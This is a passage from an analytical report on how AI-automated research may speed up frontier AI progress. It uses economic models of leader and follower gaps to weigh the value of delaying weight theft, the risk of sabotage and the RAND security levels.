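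A speed-up of this size also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing shortly before METR's report, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about an earlier warning level, which METR thinks the company's models may already have reached in July.

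### From faster progress back to faster researchers

If models are improving twice as fast, AI must be helping researchers by more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The calculation divides improvement in models between more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to contribute *a* to annual growth and training compute contributed *c*. For total growth to double while compute grows as before, algorithms must improve 2 + *c*/*a* times as fast. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple. If compute contributed half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

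Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If the supply of compute is unaffected, researchers must do four to nine times as much work for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times as much, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster.

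Cotra compares ten times the labour to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times the staff would be different, because they would lose time coordinating. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people have misjudged their own speed-up before, and Cotra's estimate depends on the square root. If AI labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, a far larger increase in labour would be needed, or no increase would be enough.

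### Whether AI researchers can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At *σ* = 0, one input can't replace the other at all, just as extra bicycle frames can't replace missing wheels. The higher *σ* is, the more an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. AI researchers might make up for scarce chips by designing smaller experiments or thinking harder about which ones to run.

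A standard formula gives the speed of research for any *σ*. Let *L* be research labour and *C* compute for experiments, both measured relative to today, and suppose they start out equally important. Then

speed = (½*L*ᵖ + ½*C*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes Cotra's square root. The table shows how many times faster research would go with more labour and the same number of chips.

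| Elasticity *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.8 and 2 give fairly similar results. With a thousand times the labour, progress is eight times as fast at an elasticity of 0.8 and more than 250 times as fast at 2. The present speed-up is therefore a poor guide to what full automation would do. The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress only 25 times as fast, which falls between the rows for 0.8 and 1.

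Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave a figure well above 1, which implies that labour could replace compute. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest current models, gave a figure near zero. Under that assumption, a company's extra compute allows few extra experiments if the largest models grow as fast as its compute. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments show what will work at full size, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from the data.

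More recent evidence counts against the lowest figures. In November, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasoned that extra labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress while compute grew no faster than before. If compute were a strict bottleneck, that could not have happened. An elasticity of 0.5 is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's figures, since in the table it caps research at twice today's speed however many AI researchers there are. (The cap would be higher if labour mattered more than compute to begin with.)

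Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and thinks this was always the more serious form of the objection. Some algorithms may have advantages only in very large models, in which case progress would slow whenever training runs stopped growing. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against such a bottleneck, but Anthropic removed the details.

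Chips are already scarce, as OpenAI's experience in August shows. New security rules cut the compute researchers could use on its most capable class of models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so researchers evidently already had other uses for it.

### Cheap models and expensive research

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' abilities. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

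If algorithms contributed most of the growth, *c*/*a* in Cotra's calculation is small. Algorithmic progress then needs to be only a little more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and researchers need a speed-up closer to fourfold than ninefold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Kaplan's account therefore makes METR's estimate easier to believe without assuming a tenfold rise in researchers' output.

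Followers can also afford a training run of this size more easily than the ones outsiders had imagined. IFP thinks the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's model a year later, if it had learned the methods developed that year.

The difficulty is learning those methods. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which favours the leader because a company with ten times as many chips can run far more experiments to find out which methods work. A follower has to search for them with fewer chips, but it can skip most of the experiments if the methods leak. Anthropic evidently thinks leaks would help followers, because it removed material from METR's report that it said "could accelerate other AI developers".

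### Why the same data lead to different forecasts

In July 2025, CSET held a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed how far automation might go. Some expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, while others expected an early plateau. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), traces the disagreement to different views of how research works.

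In one view, AI does a growing share of the research and raises productivity by 20%, then tenfold, then a hundredfold, because faster progress soon overcomes each obstacle. This feedback loop may instead die out if even a great deal of automated research yields too few improvements to sustain it. Other participants expected AI to master only some parts of the job, so the parts left to humans would limit the speed of research. In the "expanding pie" view, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

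People who expect AI progress to plateau and people who expect it to explode can both explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected a plateau saw a limit to the models' intelligence, while those who expected an explosion blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expect an explosion think it will help automate the rest. Those who expect a plateau answer that AI masters the tasks that are easiest to describe and check first, so rapid progress on them only means it will reach the harder tasks, and slow down, sooner.

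The autumn's measurements fit both accounts. The doubling of OpenAI's success rates in seven months looks like the start of an explosion, but METR found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which fits the wall. Mowshowitz takes METR's report on Anthropic as a sign that, by simple extrapolation, AI could be fully improving itself within a year. Davidson also concludes that full automation is closer than he had thought, but says the acceleration expected to follow "still could go either way".

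Even so, the new data have narrowed the argument. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the workshop, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Few people who accept METR's estimate can still claim that AI has no real effect on the pace of research. The disagreement is now about whether the effect will compound, which depends on the tasks that are hardest to test. Toner and colleagues place research ideas and strategy at the top of their ladder of abilities, and in January they knew of no benchmark for either.

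### Whether leaders gain more than followers

Leading companies probably gain more from AI than followers do. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers at frontier companies know their models' strengths and weaknesses, so they can choose suitable tasks for them. The companies also design and test models with their own research in mind, and they have internal tools that followers get later, if at all. One employee at the workshop had used such tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself.

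A follower would find it easier to pay for heavy AI use than to get access to the best models or obtain chips for the extra experiments. A company with 200 researchers, about the size Dean estimated for the leading Chinese developer in 2024, would spend $480,000 a working day if each of them used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher. That is about $120 million a year at list prices, much less than the cost of a frontier data centre.

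METR's figures contain one hint that the leader is gaining more from AI than its rivals. METR estimates 1.9 for Anthropic's models but 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic had automated more of its research than the others. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The all-developer estimate also combines followers with other American leaders. OpenAI and METR studied staff at American companies, so their data can't show how much AI helps researchers at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

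The calendar lag offers a rough check. If a follower was seven months behind in October 2025, and the leader then doubled its speed while the follower continued at the old one, the follower would be nine and a half months behind a year later. The best recent measurement, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, is six months. This suggests that followers have shared in whatever speed-up there has been, perhaps by using the leaders' models. The evidence is weak because a difference of three months is within the usual spread of estimates and the measurement leaves out the leaders' unreleased models. By October 2027, the same assumptions would put the follower fifteen and a half months behind, which measurements would clearly show.

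## What formal models say about whether the gap widens or closes

Followers are about as close to the leaders as they were a year ago, even though AI now speeds up the leaders' research. That could change if the speed-up becomes much larger or if the leaders stop sharing what they learn. Two economists, Tobias Sytsma of RAND and Li Gan of Texas A&M University, published models in 2026 that help work out what would happen in each case. Sytsma's model tracks the gap between two rivals in technology and income. Gan's separates what a follower discovers itself from what it picks up from the leader, which makes it more useful for studying the calendar lag.

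### A gap that feeds on itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when an early lead in AI becomes an economic lead that the follower can't undo. The model has two blocs, which could be single countries or alliances. It leaves out how good either bloc's AI is and follows only the gaps between them, measured in logarithms. A technology gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, and a gap of 0.5 means that the leader's technology is about 1.65 times as good. The technology gap, Δ*x*, changes each year by

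*φ* + *λ*₁Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z*.

The first term, *φ*, is the leader's head start, which lasts three to 24 months and then fades. Δ*z* is the gap in deployment (how much AI each bloc's economy uses), and *β* is how much a bloc's technology improves with experience using AI. The middle term is the important one here because *λ*₁ determines how the technology gap affects its own growth.

If the head start is over and both blocs use AI equally, only the middle term is left. The gap then halves about every five years if *λ*₁ is −0.14, because the follower copies the leader faster than the leader moves ahead, and doubles about every five years if *λ*₁ is +0.14, because the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI. A leader that starts 1.65 times as good as the follower is 1.1 times as good ten years later in the first case, and more than seven times as good in the second. Diffusion pushes *λ*₁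 down and self-improvement pushes it up, so its sign depends on which is stronger.

Fully automating AI research wouldn't necessarily make *λ*₁ positive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that full automation is not enough to make progress accelerate. Even if the leader's progress did accelerate, *λ*₁ would stay negative if the follower copied quickly enough.

The gap can also widen indirectly, through deployment and hardware. Sytsma's other equations are

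change in Δ*z* = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λ*₂Δ*z* − *τ*(Δ*z* − Δ*h*)₊

change in Δ*h* = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λ*₃Δ*h*

Δ*y* = *α*Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*).

The plus sign means that the bracket counts only when it is positive, which happens when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware advantage allows. In that case Δ*h* also replaces Δ*z* in the technology equation, because a bloc learns only from AI that it runs. The table defines the symbols and gives the values that Sytsma tried.

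| Symbol | Meaning | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Δ*x*, Δ*z*, Δ*h* | Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware | follow from the equations |
| Δ*κ*, Δ*y* | Gaps in capital and in income per person | follow from the equations |
| *λ*₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ*₂ | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
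| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | Head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| *β* | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *μ* | How much a lead in income speeds up the leader's hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *α* | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |

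In these equations, a lead can grow in two more ways, even if *λ*₁ is negative. In the first, wider use improves the leader's technology, and better technology leads to wider use. If hardware is plentiful, this loop overcomes diffusion when *βρ* is greater than *λ*₁*λ*₂. For example, if *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both −0.2, the gaps grow when *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2. In the second, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. A chip shortage protects the leader in this case, because the follower can't afford to buy as many chips.

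### How Sytsma chose the upper limit

The results depend heavily on the range for *λ*₁. The lower limit, −0.30, comes from research on how quickly industrial know-how loses its value. The upper limit has no historical precedent, so Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research.

Their estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months is equivalent to logarithmic growth of 1.4 a year. Automation might make this three to six times as fast, and Sytsma uses four, which adds three times 1.4 to the leader's yearly growth. Sytsma then assumes that half of all software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lead once followers have copied what they can. The result is

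*λ*₁ = ¼ × ½ × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

The quarter is an assumption about how much of the speed-up the leader can keep to itself, which is the point in dispute. If the leader kept half, the upper limit would be about 1.05. If it kept none, automation would add nothing to *λ*₁, and diffusion would close the gap as before.

The units also don't match. The calculation gives the yearly increase in the logarithmic gap, but the model multiplies that number by the gap itself. The two agree only when the gap is 1. If a gap of 0.5 grew by 0.5 a year, it would reach 10.5 after 20 years. Under the model's rule, with *λ*₁ at 0.5, it would reach about 11,000, and the leader's technology would be better by a factor with nearly 4,800 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that the equations are a simplification, and notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind,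 the gap would become very large but stop growing. Even so, runs near the upper limit can't be realistic over 20 years.

### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing random values from the ranges in the table and following the two blocs for 20 years. In about 20% of the runs, the gap closed. In about half, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap also widened, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end.

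The gap closed in 20% to 24% of runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start did make extreme outcomes more common, raising the share of runs with a hundredfold income gap from about 42% to about 60%. In this model, therefore, a lead of eight months instead of four makes very little difference to whether the follower catches up.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 runs reached that gap without it, nearly all of them through reinvestment in hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma's own short account, gives median times of about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

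Sytsma notes that these percentages reflect the chosen ranges and are not forecasts. Every value of *λ*₁ between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing technology from the start, and the equations make all of those diverge. With a range of −0.50 to 0.30, only three-eighths would have started that way. The ranges for *β* and *ρ* run from no effect to a very strong one because nobody has measured either for this kind of AI. The model can show which loops could keep a lead growing, but not how likely any of them is.

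Sytsma also tested late intervention, in which the follower waits to act until the leader's income is five times its own. The more effective of the two policies, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of chips. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but only 11.5% of the cases with it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that nobody can stop a software intelligence explosion once it is under way. The policy fails mostly because Sytsma made it small compared with the range of *λ*₁. Even the strongest policy reduces *λ*₁ by only 0.06, so a *λ*₁ of 0.30 falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps reinforcing itself. The advice to act early is better supported, since a loop that compounds is easier to stop while the gap is small. When the follower acted early, the same strong policy prevented about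 a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing cases.

A more basic limitation for the question of theft is that the model tracks only the technology gap, not how many months the follower is behind. A gap of 0.5 is about four months of progress for a leader whose technology doubles every six months, but almost three years for one whose technology doubles every four years. A widening gap in Sytsma's sense could therefore accompany a longer, steady or shorter lag.

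### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long an agreement to pause AI development could last between two rivals. The answer depends on how fast a follower that cheated could catch up with a leader that had stopped, so Gan needs a model of how followers make progress. In its simplest form,

follower's speed = *a* + *dG*.

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *d* is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up.

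If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*)/*d*

months. The fraction *dG*/*a* compares what the follower gets from the leader with what it finds out for itself. Suppose a follower is six months behind, is keeping pace, and gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion, so that *dG*/*a* is 4. It would then need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, twice its lag. It closes the first part of the gap quickly, but as the gap narrows there is less left to copy, and it has to cover the last part mostly through its own slow research. A follower that relied only on its own research, at a constant speed, would need just six months.

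Gan takes the two main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August proposal for slowing American AI development. The proposal puts China's lag at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. Both figures are judgements, and the proposal gives no calculation for the second. Gan sets the lag at six months and the catch-up time at 12 months. For both to hold, diffusion would have to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of China's initial progress, and China's own research would have to run at only 0.131 times the American pace at the same capability and date.

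Nobody has measured any of those three figures, and they change a lot with the inputs. In a simpler version with constant speeds and the same 12 months, a four-month lag raises diffusion's share to 94%, and an eight-month lag lowers it to 58%.

The figure for the follower's own research also looks low. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower would need only 1.7% of the leader's compute to reach 0.131 of its speed. IFP estimates that China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States, which would give 0.32. A follower six months behind and working at that speed would need diffusion for about 55% of its progress, and would catch a halted leader in about nine months instead of 12. Weaker staff or poorer data could explain the lower figure, but the AI Futures Project may also have overestimated how long China would take.

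Either way, the model suggests that followers owe much of their progress to diffusion from the leaders, provided the square-root rule is roughly right. Without diffusion, a follower would need about half the leader's compute to stay six months behind. The Chinese developers seem to have far less than that, yet their lag has held steady.

### Where the lag settles

The same equation shows what happens if the leader keeps going. Call the leader's speed *v*, and suppose that both sides' research runs at a constant speed. The gap widens as long as *v* is greater than *a* + *dG*. But as it widens, the follower learns more each month, until the two speeds are equal and the gap stops growing. Gan shows that this happens at a gap of (*v* − *a*)/*d*. Dividing by the leader's speed turns the gap into months:

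calendar lag = (1 − *a*/*v*)/*d*.

With Gan's values of 0.131 for *a*/*v* and 0.106 for *d*, the lag settles at about 8.2 months. The cases in the table use this formula but do not appear in Gan's paper.

| Case | Calendar lag | Capability gap, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 8.2 months | 1 |
| Both sides' research ten times as fast | 8.2 months | 10 |
| Follower does no research of its own | 9.4 months | 1.15 |
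| Diffusion half as fast | 16.3 months | 2 |
| Research and diffusion both ten times as fast | 0.8 months | 1 |
| No diffusion | grows by 10.4 months a year | grows without limit |

In the second row, the leader gets ten times further ahead in capability, but its lead in months stays the same. In the third row, a follower that discovered nothing at all would be only about a month further behind. As long as diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, an advantage in chips can't by itself push the lag beyond 9.4 months. If that is right, a leader can't get a longer lead through research alone and has to stop its knowledge from spreading, since halving diffusion would double the lag.

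That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a follower absorbs the same share of the gap however large the gap becomes. If the leader's research runs ten times as fast, the follower has to absorb ten times as much each month. Distillation might keep up, since a better model gives better answers to train on, but hiring people and reading papers probably would not. The follower would also need its own compute to use borrowed methods.

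Suppose instead that the follower could absorb only a fixed amount of know-how each month, while both sides' research became ten times as fast. The follower would then move at about a fifth of the leader's speed, and its lag would grow by more than nine months a year. The fifth row shows the opposite extreme, in which automation speeds up copying as much as research and the lag almost disappears. Those who expect the leader to pull away and those who expect followers to keep up disagree largely about where reality lies between these extremes, and neither model can settle that.

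A leader can also increase the lag by keeping its models in-house for longer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI companies whose internal models become visible to rivals only after a delay, and finds that a longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. In the formula for the lag, if followers could learn only from released models, each extra month of waiting would add exactly one month, so holding back each new model four months longer than now would increase the lag from 8.2 months to 12.2. Halving diffusion would add twice as much but would be much harder, because it would mean restricting what followers learn from models on sale, published research and former employees.

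Gan also estimates how much each kind of restriction would help a leader that stopped. Halving diffusion would extend the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would extend it to 13.5, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, would extend it to 13.3. These gains are modest because the follower only has to reach a fixed level once the leader has stopped. Reducing diffusion would delay the follower far more if the leader kept advancing.

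### What happens when research accelerates

The constant speeds make the formula simple, but they leave out the acceleration that automated research is supposed to bring. Gan's full model includes it. Capability runs from 0, when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If *F* is the leader's position on this scale, *B* the follower's and *t* the time in months, then with Gan's values

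leader's speed = 0.0123 × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*F*

follower's speed = 0.0016 × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*B* + 0.106(*F* − *B*).

The factor 2^(*t*/12) represents growing compute, which doubles research capacity every year. The powers of ten mean that the same chips do ten times as much research at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The leader needs 18 months to go from 0 to 1, a figure Gan also takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

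Gan doesn't report how the lag changes along the way, but it can be calculated by solving the equations forward in small steps. The next table shows the results, with scores multiplied by 100. The last column shows the results without diffusion.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Lag without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
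| 6 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 months | 10.7 months |
| 12 | 29.4 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 5.7 months | 15.1 months |
| 18 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 64.5 | 4.9 months | 19.0 months |

With diffusion, the capability gap grows elevenfold while the follower's lag in time shrinks by about a month. In Sytsma's terms this is a diverging race, yet the follower is never more than six months behind. Kokotajlo described this shrinking lead in time, which happens here because the follower has more to copy each month when the leader advances quickly.

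Without diffusion, the lag more than triples. By the time the leader surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower hasn't reached the point where the leader began. Both runs have the same software intelligence explosion and difference in compute, so the explosion alone doesn't determine whether the lag grows. The last column becomes more realistic if leaders close off the routes by which followers learn from them, as they have begun to do, and the column before it becomes more realistic if followers find ways around the barriers.

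The assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap is least reliable in the final months. The gap more than triples between months 12 and 18, so the follower would have to take in more than three times as much each month by the end. Training runs alone might make that impossible. The small fall in the lag is therefore less certain than the large difference between the last two columns.

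### Theft as a reset

Neither model includes the theft of weights, but theft is easy to add to Gan's. A thief that copies the leader's best model and can run it has the same capability as the leader that day, so the gap falls to zero. But the theft doesn't change either side's compute, and the thief has much less, so from then on its own research runs at 0.131 times the leader's pace.

So the thief immediately starts to fall behind again. At constant speeds, its lag *t* months after the theft is

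8.2 × (1 − *e*^(−*dt*)) months.

With diffusion, the thief would be 3.9 months behind after half a year, 5.9 after a year and 7.5 after two years. Without it, the thief would be 10.4 months behind after one year and almost 21 after two. A thief with a tenth of the leader's compute, and therefore 0.32 times its pace, would be slightly less far behind, at about eight months after a year.

Theft does not necessarily lose value when diffusion stops. The thief then falls behind faster, but the follower would have been far behind without the theft too. With diffusion at Gan's rate, a follower that stole nothing would still be 8.2 months behind, and a year after the theft the thief is only 2.3 months better off than such a follower. After two years the difference is about three weeks, because most of the stolen knowledge would have reached the thief anyway.

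Without diffusion, a theft has a lasting effect. Suppose a follower is 20 months behind when it steals the weights. A year later it is 10.4 months behind, but without the theft it would have been 30.4 months behind. It keeps the whole 20-month gain because it would not have gained the knowledge in those weights any other way. One theft still would not let a follower with so little compute keep pace, but it would be worth far more than a theft is today.

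In Sytsma's model, a theft would be less complete, closing the technology gap but leaving the gaps in deployment and hardware unchanged. The leader would still learn more from its wider use of AI, so the technology gap would reopen immediately. If *λ*₁ was positive, the new gap would then add to its own growth, as the old one had.

Treating theft as a reset overstates the thief's initial gain because it leaves out the weeks or months needed to get a stolen model running and the methods that the weights don't contain. It may understate the later gain, because someone who holds the weights can distil them and study them closely, and might learn faster from whatever the leader does next.

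The thief might also steal again. If it could take the leader's newest weights once a year, its lag would grow from zero to about ten months and then drop back to zero with each theft, averaging a little over five months even with no diffusion. The best Chinese developers are about that far behind now.

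## What a delay would be worth, and whether security can supply it

If followers can no longer learn much from the leader in other ways, stealing the weights gives them progress they could not have made by themselves, and delaying the theft keeps that progress from them for longer. Faster research makes each month of delay worth more, but it also leaves less time to build the security needed to delay a theft.

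### From months of delay to months of progress

Suppose the leader's models improve five times as fast as they do now, and better security means that a rival's newest stolen copy is always six months old. The delay then denies the rival what would be 30 months of progress at the present rate, provided the rival can't reach the same level by its own work within six months. If it can do so in three months, the delay denies it only 15 months of progress.

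More generally, if a rival could otherwise copy every model on the day the leader finished it, a theft delay of *D* months withholds

*v* × min(*D*, *L*)

months of progress at today's rate. Here *v* is the leader's speed compared with today's, and *L* is the rival's calendar lag if it steals nothing. The table gives the result for several speeds and lags.

| Rival's own lag | 6-month delay, today's pace | 6-month delay, twice the pace | 6-month delay, five times | 6-month delay, ten times | 2-year delay, five times |
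|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 months | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 8 months | 6 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 months | 6 | 12 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

In the extreme case, automation speeds up copying as much as research, so a tenfold speedup cuts a rival's lag from eight months to 0.8. No delay can then withhold more than eight months of progress from that rival, measured at today's pace. A long enough delay would withhold just as much today from a rival eight months behind. Faster research therefore makes delaying theft more valuable only if the rival's lag shrinks by a smaller factor than research speeds up.

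However fast AI research moves, extra delay gains nothing if the rival would finish its own model before its spies succeeded anyway, or if it doesn't have the chips to run the weights.

The timing of a delay matters when research is accelerating. In Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, and makes only about 10% of that progress in the first six months and 70% in the last six. Security that lasted only a year would fail just before the period when it could keep the most progress from rivals.

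Thirty months of progress is a large gap in areas that worry governments, such as hacking. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double with every five months of progress at today's pace. If that continued, a rival denied 30 months of such progress would be six doublings behind, a 64-fold difference.

### What the leader could do with the time

The leader could use some of its lead for safety work. IFP suggests that companies with a longer lead could move computing power from automated research to making their models safer and more secure. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

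A leader that slows down for six months to work on safety risks being overtaken if a rival can steal its model at any time, because the rival can use those months to improve the stolen copy. Protecting the weights lets the leader use part of its lead for safety work, as long as it returns to full speed before the rival catches up through its own research.

If the leader uses the six months only to race ahead, the delay may make the eventual theft worse, because the thief gets the newest model instead of the one it would have copied at the start. At five times today's pace, the newer model reflects six months of work that would now take 30, and nobody has used the time to make it safer or to prepare for its misuse. The leader has an advantage over its rival in the meantime, which could matter a great deal in a conflict, but the delay may do nothing for safety.

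Governments and companies could also use the time to strengthen their defences. IFP recommends a three-year national effort to use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and a project to rewrite critical code in safer programming languages before 2030. Six months of delay would cover only a sixth of the three-year effort.

Institutions, rather than AI research, set the pace of much of this work. Lohn told Congress's commission that AI can help write software patches, but that getting them into working systems is the hard part. Operators can't easily restart some systems, and an update occasionally crashes the computers it was supposed to protect. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack whoever is slow to install it. If research speeds up fivefold and operators install patches no faster, a six-month delay still gives operators only six months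 of work, while the thief eventually gets a far more dangerous model. Measuring the delay by the AI progress it withholds from the thief would therefore overstate its value to defenders.

The third use IFP proposes for a longer lead is to give the United States more leverage in negotiations over AI risks. A model that the other side can copy offers little leverage. Even a well-protected lead probably provides only a chance to reach an agreement, because IFP expects dangerous abilities to spread widely as training becomes cheaper. The leader also can't be sure how much time it has, because a careful thief would keep the theft secret.

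### Sabotage instead of theft

Protecting a lead could provoke rivals to do something more violent than theft. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival moved towards a monopoly on superintelligent AI. It would begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, escalate to attacks on data centres. They called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

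A rival that can quietly copy the leader's model has less reason to attack the leader's data centres, so preventing theft could make sabotage more attractive. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect weights to secure a decisive lead. The temptation to sabotage is greatest when research is fast and the rival is far behind, which is also when delaying theft withholds the most progress from the rival.

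Sabotage may not cost much either. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

Still, a rival has to know about the lead before it can act on it. Outsiders can see a new data centre from a satellite, but not how much better an internal model has become, and there is no obvious point at which a lead becomes intolerable. If research ran at five times today's pace, a government that hesitated for three months would let the leader make what is now 15 months of progress. But a government that can't tell how far behind it is might also attack on a false alarm.

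Sabotage is also rarely decisive. The leader can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and resume work in other data centres, and an open attack on a nuclear power risks war. Some of the measures that prevent theft, such as vetting staff and checking suppliers' hardware, also make covert sabotage harder, but they would not prevent a missile attack. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked possible security projects, and their top choice was a national strategy for deterring states from theft or sabotage.

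The objection therefore applies most strongly to an open bid for permanent dominance. A rival that expects to recover from a delay of several months has much less reason to risk war over it, particularly if the leader uses the time to negotiate.

### Where developers stand on RAND's scale

RAND introduced its five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting weights. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker.

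| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, describes the attackers at the top of the scale. Their operations are comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft gives a company close to fully automating its AI research as a main example of who would need SL5. The scale doesn't measure how long a stronger attacker would need to get through a lower level, so it can't be converted directly into months of theft delay.

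According to IFP, no commercial AI data centre was close to SL5, the top security level, in August 2026. AI companies' promises have also been modest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), RAND's Sella Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had promised no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. OpenAI has since expanded testing of its security controls to prepare for its Astra model, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's own scale.

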